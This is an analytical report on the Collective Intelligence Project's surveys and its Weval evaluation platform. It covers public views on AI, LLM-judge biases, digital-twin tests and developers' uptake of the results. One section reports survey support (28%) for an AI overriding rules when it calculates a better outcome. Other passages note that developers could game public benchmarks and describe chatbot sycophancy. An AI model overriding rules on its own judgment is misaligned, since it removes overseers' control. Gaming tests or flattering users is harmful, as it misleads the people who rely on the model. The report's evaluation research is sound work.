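Agnew writes that learning and adaptation scored highest, but spontaneous questions scored higher in her own figures. She concludes that people judge consciousness by sophisticated behaviour and not by what an AI says about emotions. The low score for empathy supports this, but in the follow-up answers, 39 people agreed that an AI's claim to understand human feelings had given them the impression that it was conscious. This may mean that people are not good at predicting what will affect them.

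A developer could use these results when deciding whether a chatbot should ask personal questions unprompted or talk about its own goals. Developers can increase or reduce both behaviours, which apparently make a system seem more conscious. But CIP did not ask whether people want chatbots to seem less conscious, so the results don't show which option participants would prefer.

### Regional differences and the divergence score

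CIP's "divergence score" measures how much groups of participants differ in their answers to a question, with a higher score meaning more disagreement. On the consciousness question, Agnew gives a score of 0.239 for people who had felt that AI seemed conscious or understanding, and 0.327 for those who never had. She infers that scepticism may depend on culture or religion, while the experience of AI as conscious may be more universal. She does not give the formula for the score.

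The yes-or-no answers can't support that inference. Everyone who doesn't say yes says no, so any score based on the gaps between regions must be the same for both answers. If 20% of people in one region say yes and 60% in another, the shares who say no are 80% and 40%, and the gap is 40 points for either answer. Dividing the gap by the average share would give the two answers different scores, but the rarer answer, yes, would score higher, which is the reverse of what Agnew reports.

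The scores may instead describe the explanations participants wrote. Agnew says that people who answered yes cited personal experiences, while those who answered no tended to reject the idea outright. If the scores do describe explanations, 0.327 would mean that regions disagreed more over the reasons for saying no, which doesn't show that the experience itself is more universal. Agnew also reports that Arabic-speaking regions "categorically" rejected AI consciousness while Southern Europe was open to it, but gives no percentages for either.

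The largest disagreement CIP reports was about AI's effect on personal relationships, with agreement ranging from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. Central Asia has about 1% of the world's people, so its proportional share of a round is about ten participants. The 13% could mean that one person out of eight agreed, or two out of fifteen.

Chance alone can produce large gaps between groups this small. If 22 regions each had 20 participants, and opinion in every region were split evenly, the highest and lowest regions would still typically be about 43 points apart. CIP also picked the question with the most disagreement, which makes an extreme result more likely. Some of the 75-point gap is probably real, but the true difference could be much smaller.

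CIP says this variation "proves" that universal, top-down governance of AI will fail. The argument is weak because people who disagree about whether AI harms friendships may still want the same protection against fraud, and three-quarters of the pilot's participants wanted countries to coordinate.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* claims that trust in AI companies also varies by region, with "high trust" in Asia (31.9%) and the reverse in Europe. But 31.9% is lower than the 34.6% that Agnew reports for all participants. If both figures came from the same round, participants outside Asia would have to trust AI companies more, on average, than those in Asia. The figures may come from different rounds, in which case CIP needs to publish the European figure from the same round as the Asian one.

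CIP's report on round 6 describes Africans and Middle Easterners as moderately trusting but keen on human oversight, and North Americans as optimistic about innovation but sceptical about accountability. It gives no percentages for these descriptions. A separate Gallup survey of 37 countries also found regional differences, with people in Western countries expressing high levels of worry about AI even though optimism outweighed concern overall (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

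### Certainty and distorted beliefs

In the index, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, 4.8% felt less certain, and about half reported neither. CIP's review of the year gives 47% for the first group, which may come from a different round.

CIP concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media. As evidence, its summary says that AI was three times less likely to cause doubt, which implies that about 14% of people felt less certain after using social media. To support the conclusion, CIP would also need to report how many people felt more certain after using social media, which the summary omits.

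Greater certainty can be justified, as when someone checks a suspected medicine interaction with a chatbot and gets the right answer. CIP's review mentions a study with the UK's AI safety institute in which conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. Becoming more certain is harmful when the belief is false, but asking people only how certain they feel doesn't show whether their beliefs are true.

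Participants also reported more worrying cases, in which AI seemed to have distorted someone's beliefs. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* reports that 13.7% of respondents had observed such effects in a close friend or partner. Nearly 60% knew of a deeply concerning experience when family, colleagues, acquaintances and online contacts were also counted. CIP's review gives the 13.7% figure for "someone they know", although it covers only close friends and partners.

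Neither figure is the share of people affected. If each respondent has five close friends or partners, and 3% of people show these effects, about 14% of respondents would know at least one such person. With ten each, a rate of 1.5% would give the same result. Even 1.5% would be a very large number of people worldwide. However, respondents were judging someone else's state of mind, and some may have counted a friend who used a chatbot and had strange opinions but showed none of these effects.

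CIP blames sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. It found that people prone to delusional thinking were more likely to ask AI to confirm beliefs that others had dismissed, with a correlation of 0.37. They were also more likely to feel patronised by the AI's support (0.39) and suspicious of it (0.365). A correlation of 0.37 means one measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other, a moderate link in this kind of research. But people prone to delusions may be more suspicious of everybody, so the chatbot's agreement may not have caused their suspicion.

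Loss of control was less common. In a speech transcribed on SayIt, a CIP colleague said that nearly one in ten participants felt they had little or no control over their conversations with AI.

These results are relevant to developers, who can train a model to challenge users more often. The results give them a reason to measure flattery but do not show what level to aim for. A better guide would be an experiment in which people rate their confidence in true and false claims before and after discussing them with a chatbot.

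### Jobs

Participants were gloomier about jobs than about their communities:

| Effect of AI on... | Better | Worse | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability of good jobs | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Community well-being | 53% | 23% | 24% |

CIP interprets this as fear for the labour market but not for the social fabric, which fits the figures. This finding is a useful correction to surveys limited to whether AI is good or bad overall, because many people evidently expect AI to be good for some things and bad for others.

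Among employees, 75% said their employers expected them to use AI at least weekly, and 44% said daily. CIP groups these results under the claim that the more people use AI, the more they fear its economic effects. Its summary doesn't support this claim, because it gives only totals for everyone and doesn't compare heavy users with light users. The fear could just as well be strongest among people who have never used AI at work.

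A general expectation that good jobs will become scarcer is more useful to governments planning for unemployment than to developers, who can't do much with it. Governments would still need to know which jobs people had in mind.

### Children and older people

CIP's results on children are among the most one-sided it has published. In the index, 80.7% of people saw AI as a valuable educational tool, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73.1% wanted adults to actively discourage attachment. So at least 68% (80.7 + 87.4 − 100) both saw the educational value and feared emotional dependence.

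CIP sums up the public's view as "a tutor, not a friend". That distinction may be less clear than it sounds, because according to CIP's earlier report on emotional support, people were rating AI *companions* as educational tools. If that was the question, four in five participants accepted a companion that teaches. A company designing a homework assistant with a name, a personality and a memory of the child's week would want to know whether people had approved a tutor or a companion.

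According to the same report, the support for discouraging attachment was also about schools and parents doing so. This doesn't show that participants wanted developers to discourage attachment, for example by making a chatbot for children less friendly. A question about developers would have been easy to add and much more useful to a company.

Parents were more likely than other adults to use AI companions (54.5% versus 42.2%) and were less strict about children's use of them. CIP calls this a "Parent Paradox". Parents may be more familiar with the products, or they may differ from non-parents in age and country, which CIP's summary does not take into account.

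CIP asked about using AI to help a lonely older person. Only 12.6% said that the risks generally outweighed the benefits, and nearly a third said that it depended on the individual. CIP contrasts the 12.6% with the roughly 90% who worried about children's dependence, but the questions measure different things, since someone can worry about a risk and still think the benefits are greater. People probably are more protective of children, but the real difference must be smaller than the gap between those two figures.

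### When an agent should ask first

Round 6, in August 2025, came closest to decisions that developers face. It was about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip or moving money for a user. CIP designed the round with the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum, a project of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other companies. The companies' direct interest in the answers makes them a promising audience for the results, but it is also a reason to publish the full questions.

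About eight in ten participants preferred an agent that asks permission before it acts in high-stakes situations, even if that makes it slower. CIP's examples were handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. The question is well designed by the standards of the Global Dialogues, because it includes a drawback of asking permission and concerns a design choice that every developer of agents has to make.

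It still leaves open the hardest part of a developer's choice, which is deciding which actions an agent should ask permission for. Most people would want an agent to ask before it transfers their savings, and few would want it to ask before it adds a dentist's appointment to a calendar, though both actions fit CIP's examples. An agent that asks too often may also be less safe, since people who see the same request fifty times a day tend to approve it without reading it. CIP could ask participants how much an agent may spend without permission, or which of ten specific actions it may take alone.

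Participants also wanted ways to correct AI's mistakes. Three-quarters said automatic refunds for financial errors caused by AI were very important. Of those who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error. CIP calls this expectation "nearly universal", but the figure doesn't cover other participants. Neither question seems to have included a cost, and support might fall if human backup doubled the price of a subscription.

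Nearly half of participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. Most thought a system's builders should be primarily accountable for it, ahead of users and regulators. A developer could respond by accepting liability in its terms of service, which is a more specific request than any of the public's top five statements from the 2023 assembly with OpenAI.

Few participants had experience with the uses of AI they were judging. CIP reports that letting AI handle financial tasks was "nearly nonexistent", and that only about 5% had used AI for civic or community organising. Daily use of AI in general was much higher, at 53% among people aged 18 to 35 and 42% among older adults. It was 53% among urban residents and 38% among rural ones, though the rural group in these rounds was very small.

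### Whether AI may override rules

In its review of 2025, CIP reports that 28% of participants favoured letting an AI system go against rules or authorities when "it calculates a better outcome". Developers have to settle this question when they train a model, because a rule will sometimes keep an agent from completing its task.

The answer gives developers some support for training models to obey rules, since 72% did not endorse the exception. But CIP does not report how many of the 72% disagreed and how many were unsure, or which round the question came from. The wording covers everything from an assistant that ignores an out-of-date office policy to one that defies a court, and people might well accept the first and reject the second. It also assumes that the AI has calculated correctly, which is usually the point in dispute.

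The 28% is also lower than the 37% or 38% who thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives could. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9% of participants thought AI could make better decisions but did not agree that it should override the rules. That is a reasonable position, and it is another reason not to assume that people who are confident in AI's judgement want it in charge.

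### What later rounds could add

These results date from 2024 and 2025. The findings on agents are likely to become outdated first, because few participants had let AI act for them when CIP asked. Experience could make people more willing to let an agent act alone, or a serious mistake could make them less willing. Asking the permission question again in the same words, and counting people who already use agents separately, would show which has happened.

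## Turning public answers into tests of AI models

Since 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has tried to turn public answers into evaluations that developers can run on their models, because engineers can't work out what to change from a Global Dialogue percentage alone. CIP describes a continuous loop in which public input produces shared norms, the norms become evaluations, the evaluations change how models behave, and CIP asks the public again. In 2023 it asked Americans which risks to measure and left OpenAI to build the tests. It now has its own testing platform, Weval, where outside groups can also write tests.

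### Why a test might succeed where a report fails

OpenAI responded to CIP's 2023 report in two paragraphs and did not name any evaluation it would build. A published test is harder to ignore than a report, because anyone can rerun it on later models and on competitors' models. Engineers can also use a test during training to compare versions of a model, which they can't do with a finding such as "people want more oversight."

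In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, Siddarth argues that evaluation results can move billions in investment, set regulation and influence public trust. A few famous tests do have that much influence, but most attract little attention. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, could not think of a great evaluation without a single-number score. He also thinks a test won't be widely used if it takes too much work to run or if AI researchers don't find the task meaningful.

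Weval does well on the first two points, since it is free and open-source and reports percentages. The third is harder because a researcher at an AI company may care more about whether a model can solve math problems than whether it can explain how to replace a lost identity card in Sri Lanka.

Customers may be a better source of pressure on AI developers than leaderboards, because the terms of a government contract are harder to ignore. In December 2025 the US government's budget office set truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as the two principles for all AI that federal agencies buy, according to *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*.

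### What a scoring rule leaves out

To test whether a model follows the public's preference for agents that ask permission before high-stakes actions, CIP could tell the model it has a payment tool, ask it to settle a $4,000 invoice, and check whether it asks permission before paying. Weval has experimental support for this kind of check. The model writes the command it would give, and software reads the command without running it.

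But participants never chose the $4,000 figure. The survey question left the threshold open, so whoever writes the test has to set it. The test also gives no weight to the minority who did not choose the slower, more careful agent. And a model that asks permission for even the smallest purchase would get full marks, unless a second test penalised unnecessary questions.

Developers can also raise a score without improving the behaviour that people cared about. Weval's public prompts and criteria are in the public domain, so a developer could train a model on them. Publishing the tests lets outsiders check them, which matters for a process that claims to represent the public. CIP could publish most prompts and hold back the rest, which would keep some of this benefit and make cheating harder.

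### How Weval scores an answer

A test on Weval, called a blueprint, is a text file containing prompts and a list of criteria for each. One example in Weval's guide is a question about how a news outlet should report an unproven accusation of corruption against a politician. A good answer should recommend neutral language, include the politician's response, avoid sensationalism and not present the allegation as fact.

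Software sends the prompt to each model and collects the answers. It can check simple criteria itself, such as whether an answer contains a certain word. For the other criteria, other language models act as judges and rate how fully the answer meets each one, usually as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The guide lists two default judges, Qwen3 30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If every default judge fails to return a valid rating, the system tries a version of Claude.

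Each criterion has a weight, *w*, and receives a rating, *s*. The answer's score is the weighted average:

score = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*

If an answer gets 1 on a criterion with a weight of 3, and 0.5 on another with a weight of 1, its score is 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

Authors can also list alternative sets of criteria when there is more than one good way to answer. The system averages the score of the best set with the score for the required criteria, so an answer that averages 75% on three required criteria but only 10% on its best alternative ends up with 42.5%. The platform is meant for people who don't program, so there is a real risk that authors will create alternatives by accident, through an extra level of nesting in the file. The guide warns that this happens often and can roughly halve a score.

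If an author supplies an ideal answer, Weval can also measure how close a model's answer is to it in meaning. Weval reruns public tests automatically so users can see whether a model has changed.

### Where the criteria come from

Weval's guide recommends basing a test's criteria on an authoritative source, such as a law or a human rights charter, rather than on personal opinion. This works well for a test about voting procedures but fits poorly with CIP's process, which starts with people's opinions. To test whether an agent asks permission when it should, CIP would have to treat the public's answer as the authority.

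In March 2026 none of the three featured tests on the front page, Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations*, credited the Global Dialogues:

| Featured test | Stated source |
|---|---|
| Civic, health and historical questions about Sri Lanka | Prompts from CIP's partner Factum; criteria assembled with Google's Gemini Deep Research |
| Tutoring and teaching | Education research |
| Sycophancy | User complaints and academic research |

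In India, the group SimPPL tested health advice in three of the country's languages with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed. CIP, Microsoft Research and the Indian organisation Karya ran a larger project called Samiksha, in which Karya's workers wrote and rated more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages.

A doctor can judge what safe advice about pregnancy should include better than a random sample of the public can, so these sources suit their subjects. But the tests don't show that CIP can turn a broad public's answers into criteria.

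### The trouble with AI judges

CIP's own founding engineer has given some of the best reasons to doubt Weval's scores. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, tested about a dozen models and found that small changes in how a judge receives its task could change its verdict:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Placing an answer second in a pair of equal merit | Across eight models, judges chose the second answer about 61% of the time |
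| Changing the labels on the two answers | The preference moved by 5 to 10 percentage points or more |
| Rating clarity after the other criteria | The average clarity score fell by about 3.5% |
| Rating clarity with other criteria instead of alone | One model's score for the same argument fell from 5 to 4 out of 5 |
| Using a scale of A to E instead of 1 to 5 | The average rating for sexism in the same item rose from 1.68 to 3.17 |
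| Telling the judge to avoid position bias | With one set of labels, the bias grew by more than 5 points |

The last result is especially awkward because an engineer would naturally add such an instruction to make a judge fairer. Padolsey tested models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of these biases are weaker in the stronger models released since then, but they have not disappeared.

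Not every problem in the table affects Weval. As Padolsey recommends, its judges rate each answer against criteria instead of choosing between two, so they can't favour the second of a pair. But the choice of scale, the order of criteria and the wording of instructions can still affect their ratings.

How much judging errors matter depends on how the scores are used. If a judge marks every model down by five points, the ranking stays the same, but a government that requires a score of 80% might reject a model that should have passed. If a judge favours one model's writing style, the ranking changes too. On Weval's leaderboard for safety and integrity, the top two models scored 87% and 86%, a gap so small that it could easily come from the judging.

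Padolsey proposes several safeguards:

- Use neutral labels and swap the order of answers.
- Test every part of the judge's instructions, including any meant to reduce bias.
- Try different scales and put the criteria in different orders.
- Choose several judges whose biases differ.
- Repeat the ratings to reduce random error.

Weval uses two default judges from different developers, but combining their ratings reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose two judges are both 5 points too generous and also make independent random errors of about 10 points. Averaging their ratings reduces the random error to about 7 points but leaves the shared 5-point bias unchanged. Padolsey makes the same point about panels of judges, and adds that human raters are also biased and should not be treated as a gold standard.

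Human ratings have a special role in tests based on public input because they can show what participants meant. If participants agreed that a chatbot should "treat both sides fairly", their idea of fairness is part of the standard. CIP could ask some participants to rate a few hundred answers and publish how often the AI judges agreed with them.

### A public definition of political bias

CIP's most direct attempt to derive tests from public input took place in the United States in 2025. About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives took part in a process that generated 400 prompts and 107 evaluation criteria. CIP reports "over 70% consensus across political groups" on what counts as political bias in AI. It argues that polarisation prevents experts from producing a definition that all sides will accept, but that a democratic process can produce one.

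The argument is reasonable, but CIP's review of 2025 describes the process in only one paragraph. It doesn't explain how CIP measured agreement, quote any of the criteria, or give any model's score.

The 70% figure could mean 70% support overall, 70% support within every group, or agreement on 70% of the criteria. Only the second would show that each side broadly accepted the whole definition. High average support can hide one group's opposition, as it can in the ranking of answers on Remesh.

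CIP says participants identified shared principles of "truth-seeking and ideological neutrality", the same two terms the US government uses. Participants may have arrived at similar ideas independently, or CIP may have used the government's terms to organise their answers. If CIP started from those terms, the results show more about how people interpret an official standard than about which standard they would have chosen.

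The two principles can also conflict, and a scoring rule has to settle how to handle that. The table shows how a test might score a chatbot's answer to the question "Was the 2020 US presidential election stolen?" The criteria are invented examples, since CIP's review gives no real ones.

| Criterion | Rating | Equal weights | Accuracy weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that no fraud large enough to change the result was found | 0 | 1 | 3 |
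| Explains why some people believe that it was stolen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not insult people on either side | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total score** | | **67%** | **40%** |

If the three criteria have equal weights, an answer that fails only on accuracy, because it leaves out the most important fact, scores 67%. Tripling the weight on accuracy lowers the score to 40%. Participants could agree on all three criteria and still disagree about the weights, so CIP would need to ask about the weights too.

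CIP would want AI judges because the test is so large. If all 107 criteria applied to all 400 prompts, each judge would have to make 42,800 ratings per model. CIP may apply only a few criteria to each prompt, but even with five, each judge would still make 2,000 ratings per model.

Developers already have their own tests for political bias. Anthropic gives Claude pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives and rates, among other criteria, whether it engages equally well with both. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses questions that range from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". Since companies can measure bias without CIP, a public process could mainly add legitimacy. To provide it, CIP needs to publish the criteria and how much each group supports them.

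A separate study shows what fuller results might look like. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) asked 7,434 people to rate AI answers on 20 controversial issues and collected 208,152 ratings, or 28 per person. It defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping their approval balanced.

On all 20 issues, an answer could win high approval from both sides. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but Grok's did not. Models also answered politically charged questions less well than neutral ones.

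Stray's participants judged actual answers, so the results don't depend on how an AI judge interprets a criterion. But people have to rate answers again whenever a developer releases a new model. CIP's criteria would be easier to reuse. Scoring the answers in Stray's public dataset against them would show whether the answers that score well are also the ones both sides approve of.

### Predicting how a group will answer

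The digital-twin test uses Global Dialogues data more directly. Organisations have begun to use AI models to simulate how the public might react to a policy, and individuals may soon send AI agents to negotiate for them. *Habermolt*, a 2026 paper on AI representatives in deliberation, cites CIP's framework for testing such systems. The test, which the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* introduces, has three steps:

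1. CIP gives a model a demographic profile, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, with the group's answers to some earlier questions. In CIP's example, 70% of the group found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable.
2. The model predicts how the group answered another question, such as whether emotional bonds with AI chatbots are acceptable. It must give a percentage for every possible answer.
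3. CIP compares the prediction with what people in that group really answered.

Asking for percentages makes sense because a model that named only the most popular answer could ignore a large minority. CIP also wants to know whether predictions improve when the model gets more information about a group, and whether they are equally good for different groups.

The announcement doesn't give the scoring formula, a baseline for comparison or any results. In December 2025, eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* noted that CIP had described the framework in a series of posts instead of a single technical paper. Its lead researcher, Evan Hadfield, was due to present it in February 2026 in a webinar announced in WAPOR's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*.

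A simple way to score a prediction is to measure its overlap with the real answers, using the same formula as the Global Representativeness Index. If a model predicts that 50% of a group will approve, 30% will be neutral and 20% will disapprove, and the real figures are 60%, 25% and 15%, the overlap is 1 − ½(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.90.

A model can score 0.90 without any information about the group. If the worldwide figures were 50%, 30% and 20%, repeating them would give the same score. A useful test therefore has to compare models with simple baselines, such as the worldwide result or the group's answer to the most similar earlier question.

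### Why small groups make the test unreliable

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a round of 1,050 people should include about 44 of them, roughly 22 of them women. CIP's example group is American urban women aged 18 to 25, and the "real" answers for that group would come from perhaps five people in each round.

Even a perfect model can't score well against so few people. Suppose that the true figures for a group are 60%, 25% and 15%, and the worldwide figures are 50%, 30% and 20%. These are the average overlaps that two predictions would get if CIP surveyed 10 or 500 people from the group:

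| People surveyed | Prediction using the group's true figures | Prediction using the worldwide figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Knowing the exact truth about a group improves the score by only 0.02 on average with 10 people, and by 0.08 with 500. A test on small groups could detect a difference as small as 0.02 by averaging over many questions, but a score for one group on one question would mean very little.

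Small samples also affect comparisons between groups. Few Global Dialogues participants live in rural areas, so a model's predictions for rural groups will tend to score worse even if they are just as accurate for the rural population as a whole. CIP could mistake the lower scores for bias against rural people. To avoid this, it could compare each score with the score a perfect prediction would be expected to get from a sample of the same size.

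Larger samples would not fix two other problems. The participants all belong to an online panel, so a model could predict their answers well without being able to predict the answers of people outside the panel. Because CIP publishes the data, newer models may also have been trained on the correct answers. Testing models on a new round before publishing it would solve the second problem.

### Predicting people's wishes is not the same as following them

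Agnew describes the Global Dialogues as "ground truth for model evaluations", with digital twins as an early example. Survey answers can be ground truth about what people think, but they don't settle how a model ought to behave. For example, a model could predict perfectly how many people want agents to ask permission and still spend a user's money without asking.

A high score on the digital-twin test therefore doesn't mean that a developer has followed public wishes. It is also weak evidence that an agent can represent a particular person, which is one of the uses CIP has in mind. Even if 70% of a group would accept a deal, the agent's own user might not.

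eWEEK raises a further concern, that governments might use simulated opinion to replace real consultation because it is faster and cheaper. There is no agreed standard for when a model is "representative enough", and CIP's framework doesn't set one. A good score could even encourage governments to stop asking people. For CIP, whose loop depends on returning to the public, the test would be most useful if it came with a clear statement of which decisions still require real participants.

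### What others built with the data

CIP also hoped that outsiders would find uses for the data. Its Global Dialogues Challenge attracted more than 500 participants from 30 countries in 2025. Judges assessed entries on storytelling, creativity and applicability. The overall winner, Saranyan Vigraham, made a detective game that teaches children why people in different cultures see AI differently.

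Tests of AI models were a smaller part of the results. The honourable mentions included a benchmark on how AI threats are perceived and a project to simulate the preferences of different users. The creativity winner, Megha Goel, made a tool for writing limericks with AI from hard-to-translate words, and described it as "part benchmark". These entries show that the data can inspire new tests, but they don't show that developers have a reason to use those tests.

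The Challenge also showed how easily people can read too much into small national samples. At the awards event, recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), the judge Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation was struck by how much more anxious Canadians were than Americans about AI's economic effects. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's people, so a proportional round would include about five Canadians. Ganesh Gopalkrishna Hegde, who won for applicability, mapped attitudes in more than 40 countries, and many of those national results must come from similarly few people.

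### The planned tests of truthfulness and reasoning

CIP promised an Epistemic Evaluation Suite for 2026 that would measure whether AI systems are truthful, grounded in evidence, impartial and willing to reason in good faith. Experts would set technical requirements, and public deliberation would help define the more contested qualities. The tests would run on Weval, with regularly updated leaderboards and tools that developers could use during training.

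Combining experts and the public makes sense if each has a clear role. Whether a medicine causes a side effect has to be settled by evidence rather than a vote. How much space a chatbot should give to a minority view, or when it should challenge a user's political beliefs, depends more on values. CIP would need to decide which kind of question each criterion involves before putting it to a vote.

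In March 2026, Weval's front page had three leaderboards, covering safety and integrity, global fluency, and helpfulness and reasoning. Existing tests covered parts of the planned suite, including sycophancy and whether models invent facts about things that don't exist. The suite had no leaderboard of its own, and it is unclear whether CIP has released one since.

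## What developers and governments did with the results

CIP set out to change decisions, so the most important evidence about its work is what hosts did with the results. One of its processes led to a documented change in a released AI model, and another may have contributed to a law. The rest produced replies, research or reports.

| Host | Question | Participants | Format | Output | What the host had promised | Change that can be documented |
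|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Summit for Democracy, 2023) | How will generative AI affect democracy? | Volunteers | Polis vote | Map of opinions | No host | None |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Which AI risks should be measured and reduced? | 1,000 Americans | Wiki-survey and a roundtable of six | Ranked concerns and six recommendations | To attend the roundtable and respond | A two-paragraph reply |
| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2023 | How should Taiwan respond to generative AI? | 403 online, 95 in workshops | Polis vote and workshops | Policy recommendations | To use the discussions to adjust a language model | Principles for training TAIDE, according to Tang |
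| Anthropic, 2023 | Which principles should a model follow? | 1,002 Americans | Polis vote | A public constitution | To train a research model on it | The research model, and one principle in Claude 3 |
| Creative Commons, 2023 | How should it respond to AI training on openly licensed work? | 25 voters | Polis vote | Three groups of opinion | Nothing specific | None credited to the assembly |
| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024 | How can AI support information integrity? | 447 people | Deliberative poll | Support for 17 proposals | Nothing binding | Possible influence on the anti-fraud law |
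| Various (Global Dialogues, since 2024) | Changes each round | About 1,000 per round | Remesh sessions | Open data and reports | Committed audiences agree to consider the results | None confirmed by the users CIP names |

The Collective Intelligence Project had sometimes expected more. It wrote that the results of Taiwan's 2023 process would "be incorporated into policy over the next year".

### Four grades of influence

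A host can reply to the results, use them in research, change a product or rule and credit the process, or be bound by them.

OpenAI only replied in 2023, and its reply named no decision that the assembly had changed.

Anthropic used the results in research, training a small model on the public's constitution. It thought this might be "one of the first instances" of the public directing a language model's behaviour through online deliberation. Such research shows how the public's answers would change a model, but it doesn't affect the people who use the company's products.

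The accessibility principle in Claude 3 is the only case in the table of a developer changing a product and publicly crediting the process. Taiwan's law would be a second case if Tang's account is right.

No CIP process has bound its host, and CIP's definition of a committed audience doesn't require it. Meta's Oversight Board has more power over its host company. According to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), its decisions on individual pieces of content are binding, and Meta must respond to its policy recommendations. Meta can still reject those recommendations, and the Board consists of 20 experts rather than a sample of the public.

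In July 2026 the Board published its first tests of language models. It found that leading models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board's binding power covers individual content decisions, so it has to persuade developers to act on these findings, as CIP does with its own.

### Who has used Global Dialogues

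In its review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project says that five partners used insights from the Global Dialogues "to stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". The partners are Meta, the AI developer Cohere, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, and the British and American AI safety institutes. It also says that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa included the findings in advisory reports and procurement planning, but doesn't name the governments or the reports.

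No known document from any of the five partners confirms the claim. That is only weak evidence against it, because organisations rarely publish how they decide what to test, and a survey can influence a meeting without leaving a public record. The larger problem is that the claim is so broad that it would be true if one employee at each organisation had read the results and added a question to a list.

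Meta could plausibly have used the results, since it belongs to the industry forum that helped CIP design the round on AI agents. But Meta also gathers public opinion through the Community Forums it runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the second forum on generative AI, participants discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", according to Stanford. If Meta changed its agents to suit the public, the idea could have come from either process or from neither.

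The British institute has unusually close ties to the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). CIP reports in its *2024* review that it staffed two of the institute's teams, on societal impacts and on AI and democracy. People from CIP could easily have brought its methods with them, but CIP was already ending this work when the Global Dialogues began. CIP also lists the institute among the committed audiences of 2023 and 2024, without saying which decision was involved. A team that CIP helped to build would be a less independent judge of CIP's usefulness.

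Tang had left Taiwan's ministry and joined CIP as a senior research fellow before the first Global Dialogue, so any use the ministry made of the results must have come under a successor. Tang's earlier enthusiasm for the assemblies is not evidence of such use. CIP gives no details about use by Cohere or the American institute beyond the general claim.

CIP could settle the matter by stating which question each partner used, which test or policy the partner applied the answer to, and when.

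### Whether Weval changed any models

CIP makes a stronger claim about its testing platform, Weval. It says that evaluations there "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025, but it names no model, developer or release. Anthropic said in Claude 3's documentation that the public constitution had affected the model. A similar statement about a Weval test would be good evidence for CIP's claim.

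CIP also says that it gave the governments of India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka independent assessments for oversight and procurement. In Sri Lanka, the best-described case, CIP and its partners tested models on practical civic questions before the 2025 local elections and found that most gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when told about the local context. CIP also presented its work on AI and democracy to the prime minister. This shows that a government heard about the problem, but not that it bought a different system or changed a rule.

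The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), Anthropic and the Indian organisation Karya are working on evaluations of AI advice about Indian law and farming. India's courts have more than 50 million pending cases, and a chatbot that invents a legal procedure could harm someone who can't afford a lawyer. In January 2026, CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* said that CIP would launch benchmarks with Anthropic at the New Delhi summit the following month. Anthropic may be more likely to look at the scores because it is helping to create the tests, but the partnership is not yet evidence that it has changed Claude because of them.

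These Indian tests draw more on farmers, legal needs and local conditions than on the Global Dialogues. A project from October 2026 is closer to CIP's original idea because the public helped write a test that developers can run. CIP built this evaluation of free expression with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In 2025, OpenAI ran its own public input process on the Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company had announced a "Collective Alignment" team in January 2024, in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), to build a system for bringing public input into its models. By February 2025, it was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

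The main survey, which OpenAI published that August, also had about 1,000 participants. They lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States, and had to be able to read English. They weren't required to read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer, such as political arguments or sexual content. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, scored some prepared criteria and could add their own.

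OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by following the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, participants agreed with the model on about five of the six pairs in each set of four answers, compared with an average of three for random guessing.

The 80% is a less direct measure of support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning model had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. The model may have ranked some answers highly because people tend to like them rather than because of the text. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec and seeing how far agreement fell.

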